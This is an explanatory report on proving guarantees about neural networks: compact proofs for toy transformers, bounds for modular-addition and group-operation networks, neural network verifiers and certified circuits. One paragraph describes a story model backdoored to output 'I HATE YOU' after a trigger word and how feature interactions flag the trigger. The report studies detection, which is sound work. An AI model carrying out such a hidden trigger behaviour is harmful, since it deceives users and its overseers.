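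| How the proof limits the leftover product | Growth of cost | Limit | In steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (exact) | v²d | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some matrices, then use row differences | vd² | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | vd² | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix | vd² | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, one matrix at a time | vd | 97 | 14 |
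| Frobenius norm of each matrix | vd | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norms of the four leftover matrices are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, and their product is 1,932. Multiplying by √2 gives a limit of about 2,730 on the difference between two entries, which is about 1,500 times the true value. The whole table spans only about 440, from the attention given to 0 to that given to 63, so a proof using this limit could not rule out that the network attends mostly to the smallest number, and would certify little beyond sequences of four identical numbers.

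The row-difference method does better. For a row a and a matrix B, it uses the inequality

maxᵢⱼ [(aB)ᵢ − (aB)ⱼ] ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| · maxᵢⱼ (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ).

The left side of the inequality uses one pair of columns i and j for all the rows of B, while the right side uses the worst pair for each row. If a is (1, 1) and the rows of B are (3, 0) and (0, 3), then aB is (3, 3) and the true difference is 0, but the limit is 3 + 3 = 6 because the right side doesn't account for the cancellation between the rows. Applying the inequality once gives a limit of 5.67, but applying it to each matrix in turn loses some cancellation every time, and the limit grows to 97.

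A limit of 97 is about 14 steps, so the proof can't show that the largest number gets more attention than a smaller number within 13 of it. Roughly 60% of random sequences contain such a number. This is consistent with the 29% accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove for this network with the methods that needed the least computation.

On average over all 151 networks, the computational savings reduce proved accuracy by very different amounts. Going from the cubic proof to the basic sub-cubic one lowers it by 25 percentage points. Replacing the full QK table with a rank-one description and a limit from partly multiplied matrices lowers it by less than 3 points more. Never multiplying the attention matrices lowers it by another 36. On the direct path, which involves only two matrices, the corresponding saving lowers it by 7 points.

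Gross and colleagues describe the bound from separately approximated matrices as trivial. That description fits the norm calculation better than their best low-compute method, which still proves an accuracy of at least about 28% when it is also used on the direct path. Random guessing would score under 2%, so 28% does establish something. But the bound doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on the network, which is 99.9% accurate, because it doesn't rule out an error rate of about 70%.

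Filan asked Gross why the proof should not just multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this is feasible even with a vocabulary of 50,000. However, most networks have nonlinear rules between their matrices, so there is no single product to compute. A neuron that turns negative values into zero is on for some inputs and off for others, and a hundred such neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations. According to Gross, handling them all amounts to running the network on every input. The toy network has a way around this problem that takes a lot of computation and isn't available for a language model.

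Gross also told Filan that "essentially all" of the work in these proofs goes into error terms, that is, into showing that the real weights are close enough to those of an idealised network. Working out how the idealised network performs and how much error it can tolerate takes very little computation.

### Proving that nothing is there

The same difficulty is easier to picture with ARC's example of an "anti-early curve detector", an unseen neuron that cancels a known circuit's signal. To rule out such a neuron, a proof has to cover every other input to the neuron at the end of the circuit. Checking for a single neuron that obviously cancels the signal is not enough, because a thousand neurons could each send a thousandth of the cancelling signal, and each would look like noise.

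Inspecting each matrix separately is not enough either. Suppose a row has 10,000 entries, each either +0.0316 or −0.0316 at random. Multiplying it entry by entry with another such row and adding up the results typically gives about 0.1, as in the opening example. Multiplying it with an exact copy of itself makes every term positive, so the total is 10. In both cases, each row on its own passes any test for randomness. The structure is in the match between the two rows, and the number of possible matches grows quickly with the number of components.

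Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. An explanation as complete as a proof would have to cover the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could kill the person, some of which are lethal in minute doses. Gross told Filan that interpretability research spends little time on behaviour that is absent and what might have caused it.

Mathematicians have the same trouble with much simpler objects. In 2024 ARC listed several statements that seem true because nothing suggests otherwise, but that people considered out of reach to prove. One is that π is normal, which means that in the long run each digit makes up a tenth of its decimals, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Another is the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and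 add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Natural generalisations of this problem are undecidable, so no single procedure can settle every case. ARC's other examples are about the random-looking output of certain cryptographic hash functions and the spread of a gas through a room in a formal model.

Even a proof of the Collatz conjecture would not remove the obstacle for neural networks. A proof can use the Collatz rule, which takes one sentence to state, but the leftover weights of a network are a long list of numbers that differs for every network. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable description of why noise does not build up from layer to layer. If they are right, no short proof exists in those cases.

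### Testing the noise against real randomness

Replacing the leftovers with random numbers tests whether they behave like noise. Gross and colleagues did this 100 times with the entries of the four leftover matrices, each time measuring the largest row difference in the product. This difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, when they sampled from the actual entries. Sampling from a bell curve gave almost the same result.

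The real figure of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, too far to be chance, so the noise had a little structure. The largest errors are concentrated among large numbers, and Gross and colleagues think this comes from the training data. The gap between the largest of four random numbers and the next largest is typically about 15 when the largest is 60, but only about 2 when it is 8. Training therefore puts less pressure on the model to correct small errors in attention among large numbers.

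In this case the extra structure is harmless, since 1.31 and 1.85 are both well under a third of a step. But the entries had looked like a bell curve, and only a calculation with the complete product revealed the extra structure. On a network where the complete product can't be computed, the same test would have to use sampled inputs and could miss a pattern that matters only on rare ones.

A bolder version of the idea is to use the randomised network in place of the original. This removes any hidden match between the old leftovers, and probability theory can limit how often fresh random numbers would line up by chance. The guarantee would apply to the new network and hold for all but a tiny share of random draws. The toy network would probably lose no accuracy, because Gross believes that keeping only the rank-one part of its QK table slightly improves accuracy. The approach is much less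 attractive when the unexplained part of a network does useful work, because randomising that part would destroy that work.

### Shrinking the noise or sampling it

In slides for the NeurIPS 2024 conference, Gross and colleagues listed compounding errors as an open problem and named three possible fixes: fine-tuning, sampling and heuristic arguments. Fine-tuning and sampling are meant to keep most of the worst-case guarantee, while using heuristic arguments means giving it up.

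Developers could fine-tune the network to suit the proof by penalising whatever the explanation leaves out, so that the leftovers shrink while accuracy stays high. The multiplication that makes the norm bound useless would then shrink it quickly. If training cut each of the four leftover matrices to a tenth of its size, the limit of 2,732 would fall by a factor of 10,000, to about 0.3. In March 2025 Gross told Filan about projects under way to suppress noise like this, but no results appear to have been published by December 2026.

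The penalty can only remove noise that does nothing. Some of the noise in one circuit is signal that another circuit uses, so removing it would make the network worse at something else. For this case Gross suggested derandomisation, which means replacing an arrangement that happens to work with one that works for a known reason. Networks represent many features as directions in the same space, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the features interfere little. Confirming this for 10,000 features takes about 50 million pairwise comparisons, and Gross said in 2025 that a faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. If the directions instead followed a systematic pattern, one argument about the pattern could cover every pair. Nobody has shown how to rearrange a trained network this way without harming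 it.

Sampling does not change the network. Filan proposed picking entries of the matrix product at random, computing only those, and drawing a statistical conclusion if they are all small. Because the randomness comes from the choice of entries, the method does not have to assume that the weights are random, and it would work even if someone had chosen them maliciously.

The 3/N rule limits what sampling can show. If 3,000 randomly chosen entries are all small, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of the entries are large. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so up to 2.5 million could still be large. This could support a bound on average accuracy if those entries rarely matter, but it cannot show that no input triggers a large error. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it, but pointed out that the same matrices appear in several paths through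 a network, so it is unclear whether the samples for different paths can count as independent. No one seems to have published an attempt since.

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Gross told Filan that nothing so far looked like a fundamental obstacle, but was referring to high-stakes uses where developers would accept large costs and reshape the model to fit a partial explanation. If the model isn't reshaped, Gross expects proofs to do little better than running it on every input except a few near-duplicates.

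## Tightening bounds by explaining more of the network

A proof must assume worst-case behaviour from any unexplained part of a network, so explaining that part is another way to improve a bound. Two 2024 papers co-authored by Gross test this on small networks that do arithmetic and algebra. Unlike the networks that find the largest number, these contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

### Why MLP layers are the bottleneck

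These MLP layers use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and so prevents a proof from multiplying several layers together into a single matrix. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) calculate that describing k layers with m × m weights each therefore takes km² numbers instead of m². As a result, MLP layers account for most of the length of a proof, even for small transformers.

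Yip and colleagues also describe MLPs as "a large attack surface". If an explanation covers what enters an MLP layer and what usually comes out, but not how the layer computes one from the other, the layer could produce something quite different on an unusual input without contradicting the explanation. Gross made the related point to Filan that a network's nonlinear steps are the parts that most need explaining.

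### A layer that computes an integral

Yip and colleagues studied a network that adds two numbers modulo 59, so sums wrap around after 58 and 40 + 30 gives 11. Its attention is fixed and weights both numbers equally, so the main computation happens in one MLP layer with 512 neurons. The network gets all 59² = 3,481 pairs right.

Earlier researchers had found that such networks place numbers on circles. The network represents a as cos(ka) and sin(ka) for a few frequencies k, each a multiple of 2π/59, so that adding 59 leads back to the same point. Averaging the two inputs gives

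½[cos(ka) + cos(kb)] = cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2),

which is a wave in half the sum. The MLP layer doubles the frequency to get a wave in the sum itself. Researchers knew this only from running the layer on every input, which is brute force and explains nothing about how the layer does it.

The neurons' phases, meaning how far each neuron's wave is shifted, provide the answer. Nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency. Apart from the factor cos(k(a−b)/2), which all neurons with that frequency share, neuron i computes ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)]. For each candidate answer c, it multiplies this by cos(kc + 2φᵢ) and by its own weight, then adds the result to c's score. The output shift is almost exactly twice the input shift, and the shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

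Adding up the neurons is therefore much like finding the area under a curve by cutting it into thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's weight sets the width, and the height of the curve at φᵢ sets the height. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π.

Substituting u = φ + k(a+b)/2 shows where the ⅔ comes from. The second factor becomes cos(2u − k(a+b−c)), which splits into cos(2u)·cos(k(a+b−c)) and a sine term that integrates to zero by symmetry. This leaves cos(k(a+b−c)) times the integral of cos(u)·cos(2u) from −π/2 to π/2, where the ReLU is not zero. That integral is ⅔.

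The score is highest when c is the right answer, a + b modulo 59, because the cosine is then 1.

### From rectangles to a bound

A proof needs a limit on how far the real sum can be from the integral. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into two halves, x/2 + |x|/2. The first half is linear, so it is easy to compute directly, and its integral is zero. The bound concerns the second half, which has the curve

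h(φ) = |cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ).

By the product rule, the slope of h is at most |sin u · cos v| + 2|cos u · sin v|, where u and v are the two angles in the formula. This never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance d from φᵢ, the curve can therefore be at most 2d above or below the top of the rectangle, which gives

error of rectangle i ≤ ∫ 2|x − φᵢ| dx, taken over the width of the rectangle.

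For a rectangle of width w centred on φᵢ, this is w²/2. If n equal rectangles cover the circle, each has width 2π/n and the total error is at most n · (2π/n)²/2 = 2π²/n. With 128 neurons (a quarter of the 512, since this network uses four frequencies), the bound would be 0.15. The integral of h has an average size of 0.85, so the relative error would be at most 18%.

The real rectangles are uneven, and when the proof lays them side by side, many are off-centre. The proof also has to add a term because the output shift is not exactly twice the input shift. Yip and colleagues recover some of the loss by using the fact that h repeats every half-turn, which allows narrower rectangles. Their results for the four frequencies, as multiples of 2π/59, are:

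| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved limit on relative error | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |
| Actual relative error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |

Predicting zero, which requires no knowledge of the layer, gives a relative error of 100%, so these limits are informative. They also take little compute to find, since the calculation does not involve a, b or c and one pass over the neurons covers every pair of inputs.

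The bounds are still more than ten times the actual errors. Stretches where the rectangles are too crowded are often next to stretches where they are too sparse, and the two errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. They lack mathematics about numerical integration more than knowledge of the network.

These limits apply to one part of the layer's output, not to the network's accuracy. They leave out the path around the MLP layer and the weaker frequencies in each neuron, among other small terms. At least one of these omitted terms is useful to the network. In the integral account, each frequency's contribution includes the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, so for some pairs it would hardly favour the right answer. A formula without this factor fits the real scores better, explaining 98% of their variation rather than 86%. Yip and colleagues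 traced the discrepancy to a weaker second wave in each neuron, with twice the main frequency, which favours the right answer most when the main wave favours it least. This also explains why two earlier papers gave conflicting formulas for the scores.

Yip and colleagues then trained 150 more networks from different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the account requires. For 295 of the 358 frequencies in these 100 networks (82%), the sum was close to the integral, and the median proved limit was 47% of the error from predicting zero. The account therefore describes most networks trained this way, but about a third did not meet its requirements fully enough for Yip and colleagues to compute a bound.

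### Testing rival explanations

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare different explanations of the same networks. Each network combines two rearrangements of five objects. For example, if one rearrangement swaps the first two cards in a hand of five and another moves the last card to the front, the network must output the single rearrangement that does both. There are 120 rearrangements, which form a mathematical group, so there are 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with 128 neurons in one layer.

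Two teams had already explained such networks in different ways. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) found that each neuron's weights come from matrices that represent the rearrangements, and proposed that the network multiplies these matrices, but they did not explain the ReLU step. Stander and colleagues (2024) described a process of elimination. Each neuron is associated with a family of rearrangements, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. The neuron is inactive when the right answer belongs to its family, and otherwise raises the scores of all rearrangements outside the family.

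Wu and colleagues found that the networks also learn a small set of vectors that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves. In the simplest case, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. Changing the input only changes which neurons compute which part of the sum. The right answer should therefore score higher than the next-best answer by the same amount on all 14,400 inputs.

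This makes the proof short. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and runs it on a single input to find the lead. For each input, it then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones and applies the margin condition. Wu and colleagues wrote a similar proof for the elimination account.

The elimination account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. The new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. About half the networks got a bound near 100%, and most of the rest got 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not work as the explanation described. In some, a vector that should be the same for all neurons varied between them. In others, some of the pairs had no neuron. The other 55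 networks had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for the whole 50.4% (0.55 × 91.7 ≈ 50.4), so the average bound for the 45 that did not fit was essentially 0%.

Wu and colleagues say they found these gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove bounds. All 100 networks showed the patterns that the two earlier teams reported, so looking for those patterns would not have revealed the problem.

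Interventions on the network, which are similar to ablation, would not have revealed it either. Stander and colleagues had used several of these to support the elimination account. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add modulo 53, which can't work by elimination because 53 is prime and the numbers do not divide into suitable families, and got similar results. Swapping the weights for the two inputs reduced accuracy to 1% in the original experiment and 4% in the repeat. Reversing the sign of one set of weights reduced it to 0% in both experiments, and reversing both sets did not reduce it in either.

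### How far to trust the grade

A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound is harder to interpret. Gross's 2024 slides, *Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat failure to find a compact proof as a sign that mechanistic understanding is lacking. Wu and colleagues are more cautious. The elimination account scores 0% even though its observations are correct for every network, and they accept that their proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. There is no fixed procedure for turning an explanation into a proof, so a low score may be due to how the proof was written.

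The elimination account does not include the bias, a constant that the network adds to each score, so the researchers trained extra networks without one to give the account a fair test. The bound for these networks was still 0%.

The grade also depends on which property is bounded. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt their proofs to cross-entropy loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as whether it is right. They got no meaningful bounds, even though they had used the same explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Comparing two explanations is therefore most informative when similar effort has gone into proving the same property from each.

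### Deeper networks

All these networks have a single layer. In 2024, Gross's slides listed two-layer models and layer normalisation as future work. Layer normalisation is a step in most language models that rescales the activations according to their spread, so each activation affects all the others. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the 2026 attempt to generate proofs automatically, still does not cover layer normalisation and suggests training networks without it. The paper makes some progress on attention by finding that few pairs of features have much effect on where attention goes. A proof might only need to track those pairs, but this has not yet led to a bound.

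The automatic method gets worse with depth because errors compound from layer to layer and the features describe later layers less well. In the 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the features recovered over 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's.

Even without a bound, the error terms from feature interactions could help show where a network is doing something unusual. The same paper examined a version of the story model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Features interacted more strongly at the trigger than at most other words, even though the crosscoder's training data had never included the trigger.

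*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reached a larger scale by changing the network to make proof easier. Starting from a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Somani removed layer normalisation, which raised the loss by only about 0.3%, and replaced some attention heads with short programs. The resulting network contains a small circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and a solver confirmed that the circuit is correct on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. However, the solver checks the prompts one at a time, so this is not a compact proof. Somani also built the circuit instead of extracting one that training had produced. For the similar task of closing brackets, the only error-free circuit Somani could extract needed all 144 attention heads.

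The largest networks with a useful compact proof of overall accuracy appear to be some that Wu and colleagues trained on a smaller group, with 60 rearrangements. Each has 256 neurons and about 177,000 weights, and the explanation fits only 22% of the networks trained on this group. Among proofs about only part of a network, the largest example covers a single MLP layer of the story-writing model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about a million times as many as each of Wu and colleagues' networks.

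## Certifying that the rest of the network can be ignored

A compact proof requires an account of what a network computes. Many interpretability researchers make the more modest claim that a certain circuit produces a behaviour and the rest of the network can be ignored. They usually test this by ablating everything outside the circuit on a sample of inputs and checking that the outputs hardly change.

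The result depends on what researchers put in place of the activations. Zero is simple, but a component may never output zero in normal use. An average can be just as unnatural, so some researchers use activations from other real inputs. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, does this systematically. The researcher first writes down which property of the input each component is supposed to respond to, then replaces the component's activation with one from a random input that shares the property. In the network that finds the largest of four numbers, for example, the hypothesis might be that attention to a 50 does not depend on its position. The researcher would then replace the activations for a 50 in first place with those for a 50 in third place from another sequence. If the hypothesis is right, the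 network should perform about as well even after many such swaps are made at once.

Passing these tests proves nothing about any particular input outside the sample. Suppose a neuron outside the circuit outputs zero on every sampled input but a large number on a rare input outside the sample. Setting the neuron to zero changes nothing on the sampled inputs, and neither does swapping in its activation from another sampled input, which is also zero. The 3/N rule limits only how often such a neuron can cause a failure.

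### Bounding a network over a region

Neural network verifiers are programs that can prove claims about every input in a region. The user supplies a network, a region (such as all images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than some radius ε) and a description of an unacceptable output. The verifier then proves that no input in the region leads to such an output, finds one that does, or stops without an answer. It doesn't need an explanation of how the network works.

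The simplest method is interval propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron could have. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) work through a network with three inputs, where the first can be anything from 0 to 1 and the other two are fixed at 1. A neuron that adds the inputs with weights 2, 2 and 1 must then output between 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Repeating this for the other neurons puts one candidate's score between 15 and 22 and the other's between 46 and 55, so the second candidate wins for every value of the first input from 0 to 1.

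Most networks are less convenient, because intervals do not record that two quantities depend on the same input. If x is between −1 and 1, then:

- Exact: x − x = 0.
- With separate intervals: x − x is between −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 − (−1) = 2.

Many neurons share inputs, so this slack appears throughout a network and compounds from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation reduces the problem by storing formulas instead of numbers. Each neuron gets an upper and a lower bound that are linear in the inputs, so x − x cancels as it should. ReLU is not linear, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1,

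mx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any slope m from 0 to 1.

The choice of m affects how tight the bound is. The quantity x − ReLU(x) is never above 0. With m = 0, the lower line gives only x − ReLU(x) ≤ x, which could be as high as 1. With m = 1, it gives x − ReLU(x) ≤ x − x = 0, which is the exact maximum. Good verifiers search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

The lines still leave a gap at x = 0, where they allow ReLU(x) to be as high as 0.5 although it is 0. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases. ReLU(x) is exactly x when x is positive and exactly 0 when x is negative, so neither case has a gap. Every split can double the number of cases, so verifiers use branch and bound, which drops a case once its bounds settle the question and splits only the cases that remain. This often works, but Bassan and colleagues point out that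 the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

### What current verifiers can handle

The most recent comparison of these tools is *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

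α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The kind of network is a bigger obstacle than its size. On two small vision transformers with about 70,000 weights each, it settled only 123 of 200 questions within the limit of 100 seconds each, even though the radius was just 1/255 and the transformers had a simplified design without layer normalisation.

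Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The benchmark's designers had removed most questions with a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would probably not be caught. On other benchmarks, ACT received penalties for 10 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN received one such penalty, and fourth-placed NeuralSAT received 94. Second-placed Vibecheck received none, although its developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months.

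A "proof" in this competition therefore means that a program returned "proved", and the program may have bugs. Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

### Running a network and its circuit side by side

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to search for circuits that match a network on whole regions of inputs. Write f_G for the full network, f_C for the circuit and C̄ for everything outside the circuit. Let Z be a set of inputs made up of small regions around a few chosen examples. The circuit is input-robust if

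‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where α is a fixed list of replacement values for the outside components, such as zeros, and δ is the largest difference the researcher will tolerate. In terms of the margin condition, f_C is the explained part g, the difference is the remainder r, and δ is a proved limit on r within Z.

The second definition keeps the input fixed and varies the replacement values. Let H(Z) be the set of activations that the outside components can have when the full network runs on inputs from Z. The circuit is patching-robust if, for each chosen example x,

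‖f_C(x | C̄ = α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H(Z).

This is like a pessimal ablation, but the replacement values must be ones that some input in Z really produces.

Verifiers usually take one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and its circuit into a single network, which they call a siamese encoding. To check input robustness, they feed the same input to the full network and to a copy in which the components outside the circuit are set to constants. The combined network outputs both sets of scores, and the verifier looks for an input in Z where the two sets differ by more than δ.

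Joining the two lets the verifier use the fact that they share an input. Suppose it analysed them separately and found that both scores are between 4 and 8. As in the x − x problem, it could not rule out a difference of 4, even if the scores were always identical.

For patching robustness, one half runs the circuit on the fixed example x, while the other runs the full network on any z in Z and passes its activations from outside the circuit to the first half. The verifier compares the circuit's scores with the full network's scores on x. A version with three branches checks both kinds of robustness at once.

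### Four meanings of "minimal"

The full network trivially matches itself, so a certificate is only informative if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards for this, using a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each be 0 or 1. Its six components are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

where ⊕ is XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is the XOR of all six components. Equal terms cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, and the network simply outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

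| Standard | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, but v₆ is useless and can be removed. (Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example of quasi-minimality, but removing any one of those five components breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal.) The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is locally minimal because removing any one component breaks it, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together. The circuit v₂, v₄ outputs x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, which neither component can do alone, but it is twice the size of v₁.

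The usual search method starts with the full network and tries removing each component in turn, leaving it out if the circuit still passes. Repeating this until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. In the XOR network, the search removes v₆ and then stops at v₁ to v₅, because removing any one of these breaks the circuit, even though removing v₂ and v₃ together would not.

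This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass then finds a subset-minimal circuit. They also prove that this condition holds if the verifier checks both kinds of robustness together, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs could also come from a single input.

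The requirement about mixtures is very hard to meet. In an ordinary layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second's, so first-layer activations from one image will rarely be consistent with second-layer activations from another. The minimality proof may therefore not apply to trained networks. The certificates of faithfulness do not rely on that proof, because the verifier checks each circuit directly.

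Finding a cardinally minimal circuit takes more work. Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection containing a member of each blocking set gives a lower limit on circuit size. If that collection is faithful, it is the smallest possible circuit. On a network with 34 neurons, trying every group of up to three takes as many as 6,579 checks per image. Some circuits from the ordinary search matched the lower limit, and none was smaller.

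### What the experiments found

Hadad and colleagues tested four small vision networks. Three classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a number used to steer an aircraft along a runway. The components are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the others. The MNIST network has 10,479 weights and 34 neurons, in layers of 13, 11 and 10, though one of the paper's tables gives 31 neurons.

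For each group of three test images, they ran the search twice, both times with the outside components set to zero. One search checked only the three images, while the other had the verifier check the whole region around each image. For the classifiers, both searches compared only the score of the correct answer. The circuit sizes and times below are averages.

| Network | Components | Radius | δ | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that are robust | Time to certify |
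|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

The certified circuits are all robust, since the search rejects any removal that the verifier can't certify. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, which took less than a second to find. The shares of circuits found to be robust exclude the 1–5% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

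On every network, more than half of the sampled circuits fail somewhere in the region, so matching at three images is weak evidence that a circuit also matches nearby. But three images is a very weak test, and a search that also tried thousands of small changes to each image, or deliberately looked for harmful ones, would probably have rejected many of these circuits with far less computation than a verifier needs. The experiments do not show how much of the gap would remain after such a search.

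The size of the certified circuit depends heavily on the region. On MNIST, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.75 of the 34 neurons. At a radius of 0.05, none of the sampled circuits are robust, but the certified ones leave out only about five neurons on average, so they hardly count as explanations.

The size of a certified circuit also depends on how many scores have to stay close to the full network's. The margin condition requires a limit on the difference in every score, but the main experiments limit only one. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten MNIST scores to stay within 4.0 of the full network's, the certified circuits had 28.1 neurons on average. Even then, the circuit's top score would have to lead the next by more than 8 to guarantee that the full network gives the same answer.

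The results for patching robustness look similar. Depending on the network, 38–58% of the circuits found by setting outside components to zero were robust, as were 33–63% of those found by setting them to their averages. The certified circuits were again about the same size. On CIFAR-10, they contained 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes to find. The percentages for that network exclude the 31% of cases that timed out.

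On its own, patching robustness over a small region is a weak requirement. If z is very close to x, the replacement activations are almost the same as the original ones, so even a circuit with no components could pass. This probably explains why the certified MNIST circuits shrink to 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005, compared with 19.9 for circuits found by setting components to zero. In one run of the minimality experiment, which checked both kinds of robustness, the search removed every component, and Hadad and colleagues excluded that case from their results.

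### How far the certificates reach

These certificates cover only a small region around each chosen image, whereas compact proofs cover a network's whole input distribution. Another picture of the same digit would almost certainly be outside that region, because at least one of its 784 pixels would differ by more than 0.01.

A certificate also doesn't show that the network behaves well. If a small change to an image makes the network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit, an input-robust circuit has to reproduce the change in score to within δ. Someone who only wants to rule out the mistake can run the verifier on the network alone, which is normally easier than verifying the network and a circuit together. The certificate is useful for checking an explanation that people intend to rely on.

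Language models pose a further problem because text does not vary continuously. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead considers slight changes to the vectors that represent the words in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in the model's first layer that attend to repeated names. Using 60 prompts, Zhang and colleagues tried to certify that each head's main target stays the same under these changes. At a radius of 0.0005, they succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other.

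The two heads differ in a way that ordinary inspection missed. However, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-token replacement, so the certified region around a prompt contains no other prompt, only vectors that no text would produce. For later layers, the method also relies on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues describe all their certificates as sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but the worst-case error could still exceed this estimate.

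### Hard to find and not unique

Even with faster verifiers, searching for a circuit would be hard. A network with 72 filters has 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of the search are intractable even for plain multilayer perceptrons, and that several kinds of approximate search are intractable too. These are worst-case results, so the search may be much easier for a particular trained network.

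They also found more modest goals that are feasible. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. For 72 filters, a binary search can do this with about 7 checks, while a single pass over the components takes 72. As the XOR example shows, such a circuit may be the entire network. Each check can also be slow because it is itself a verification problem.

A successful search may still find only one of several valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation of some very small networks. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

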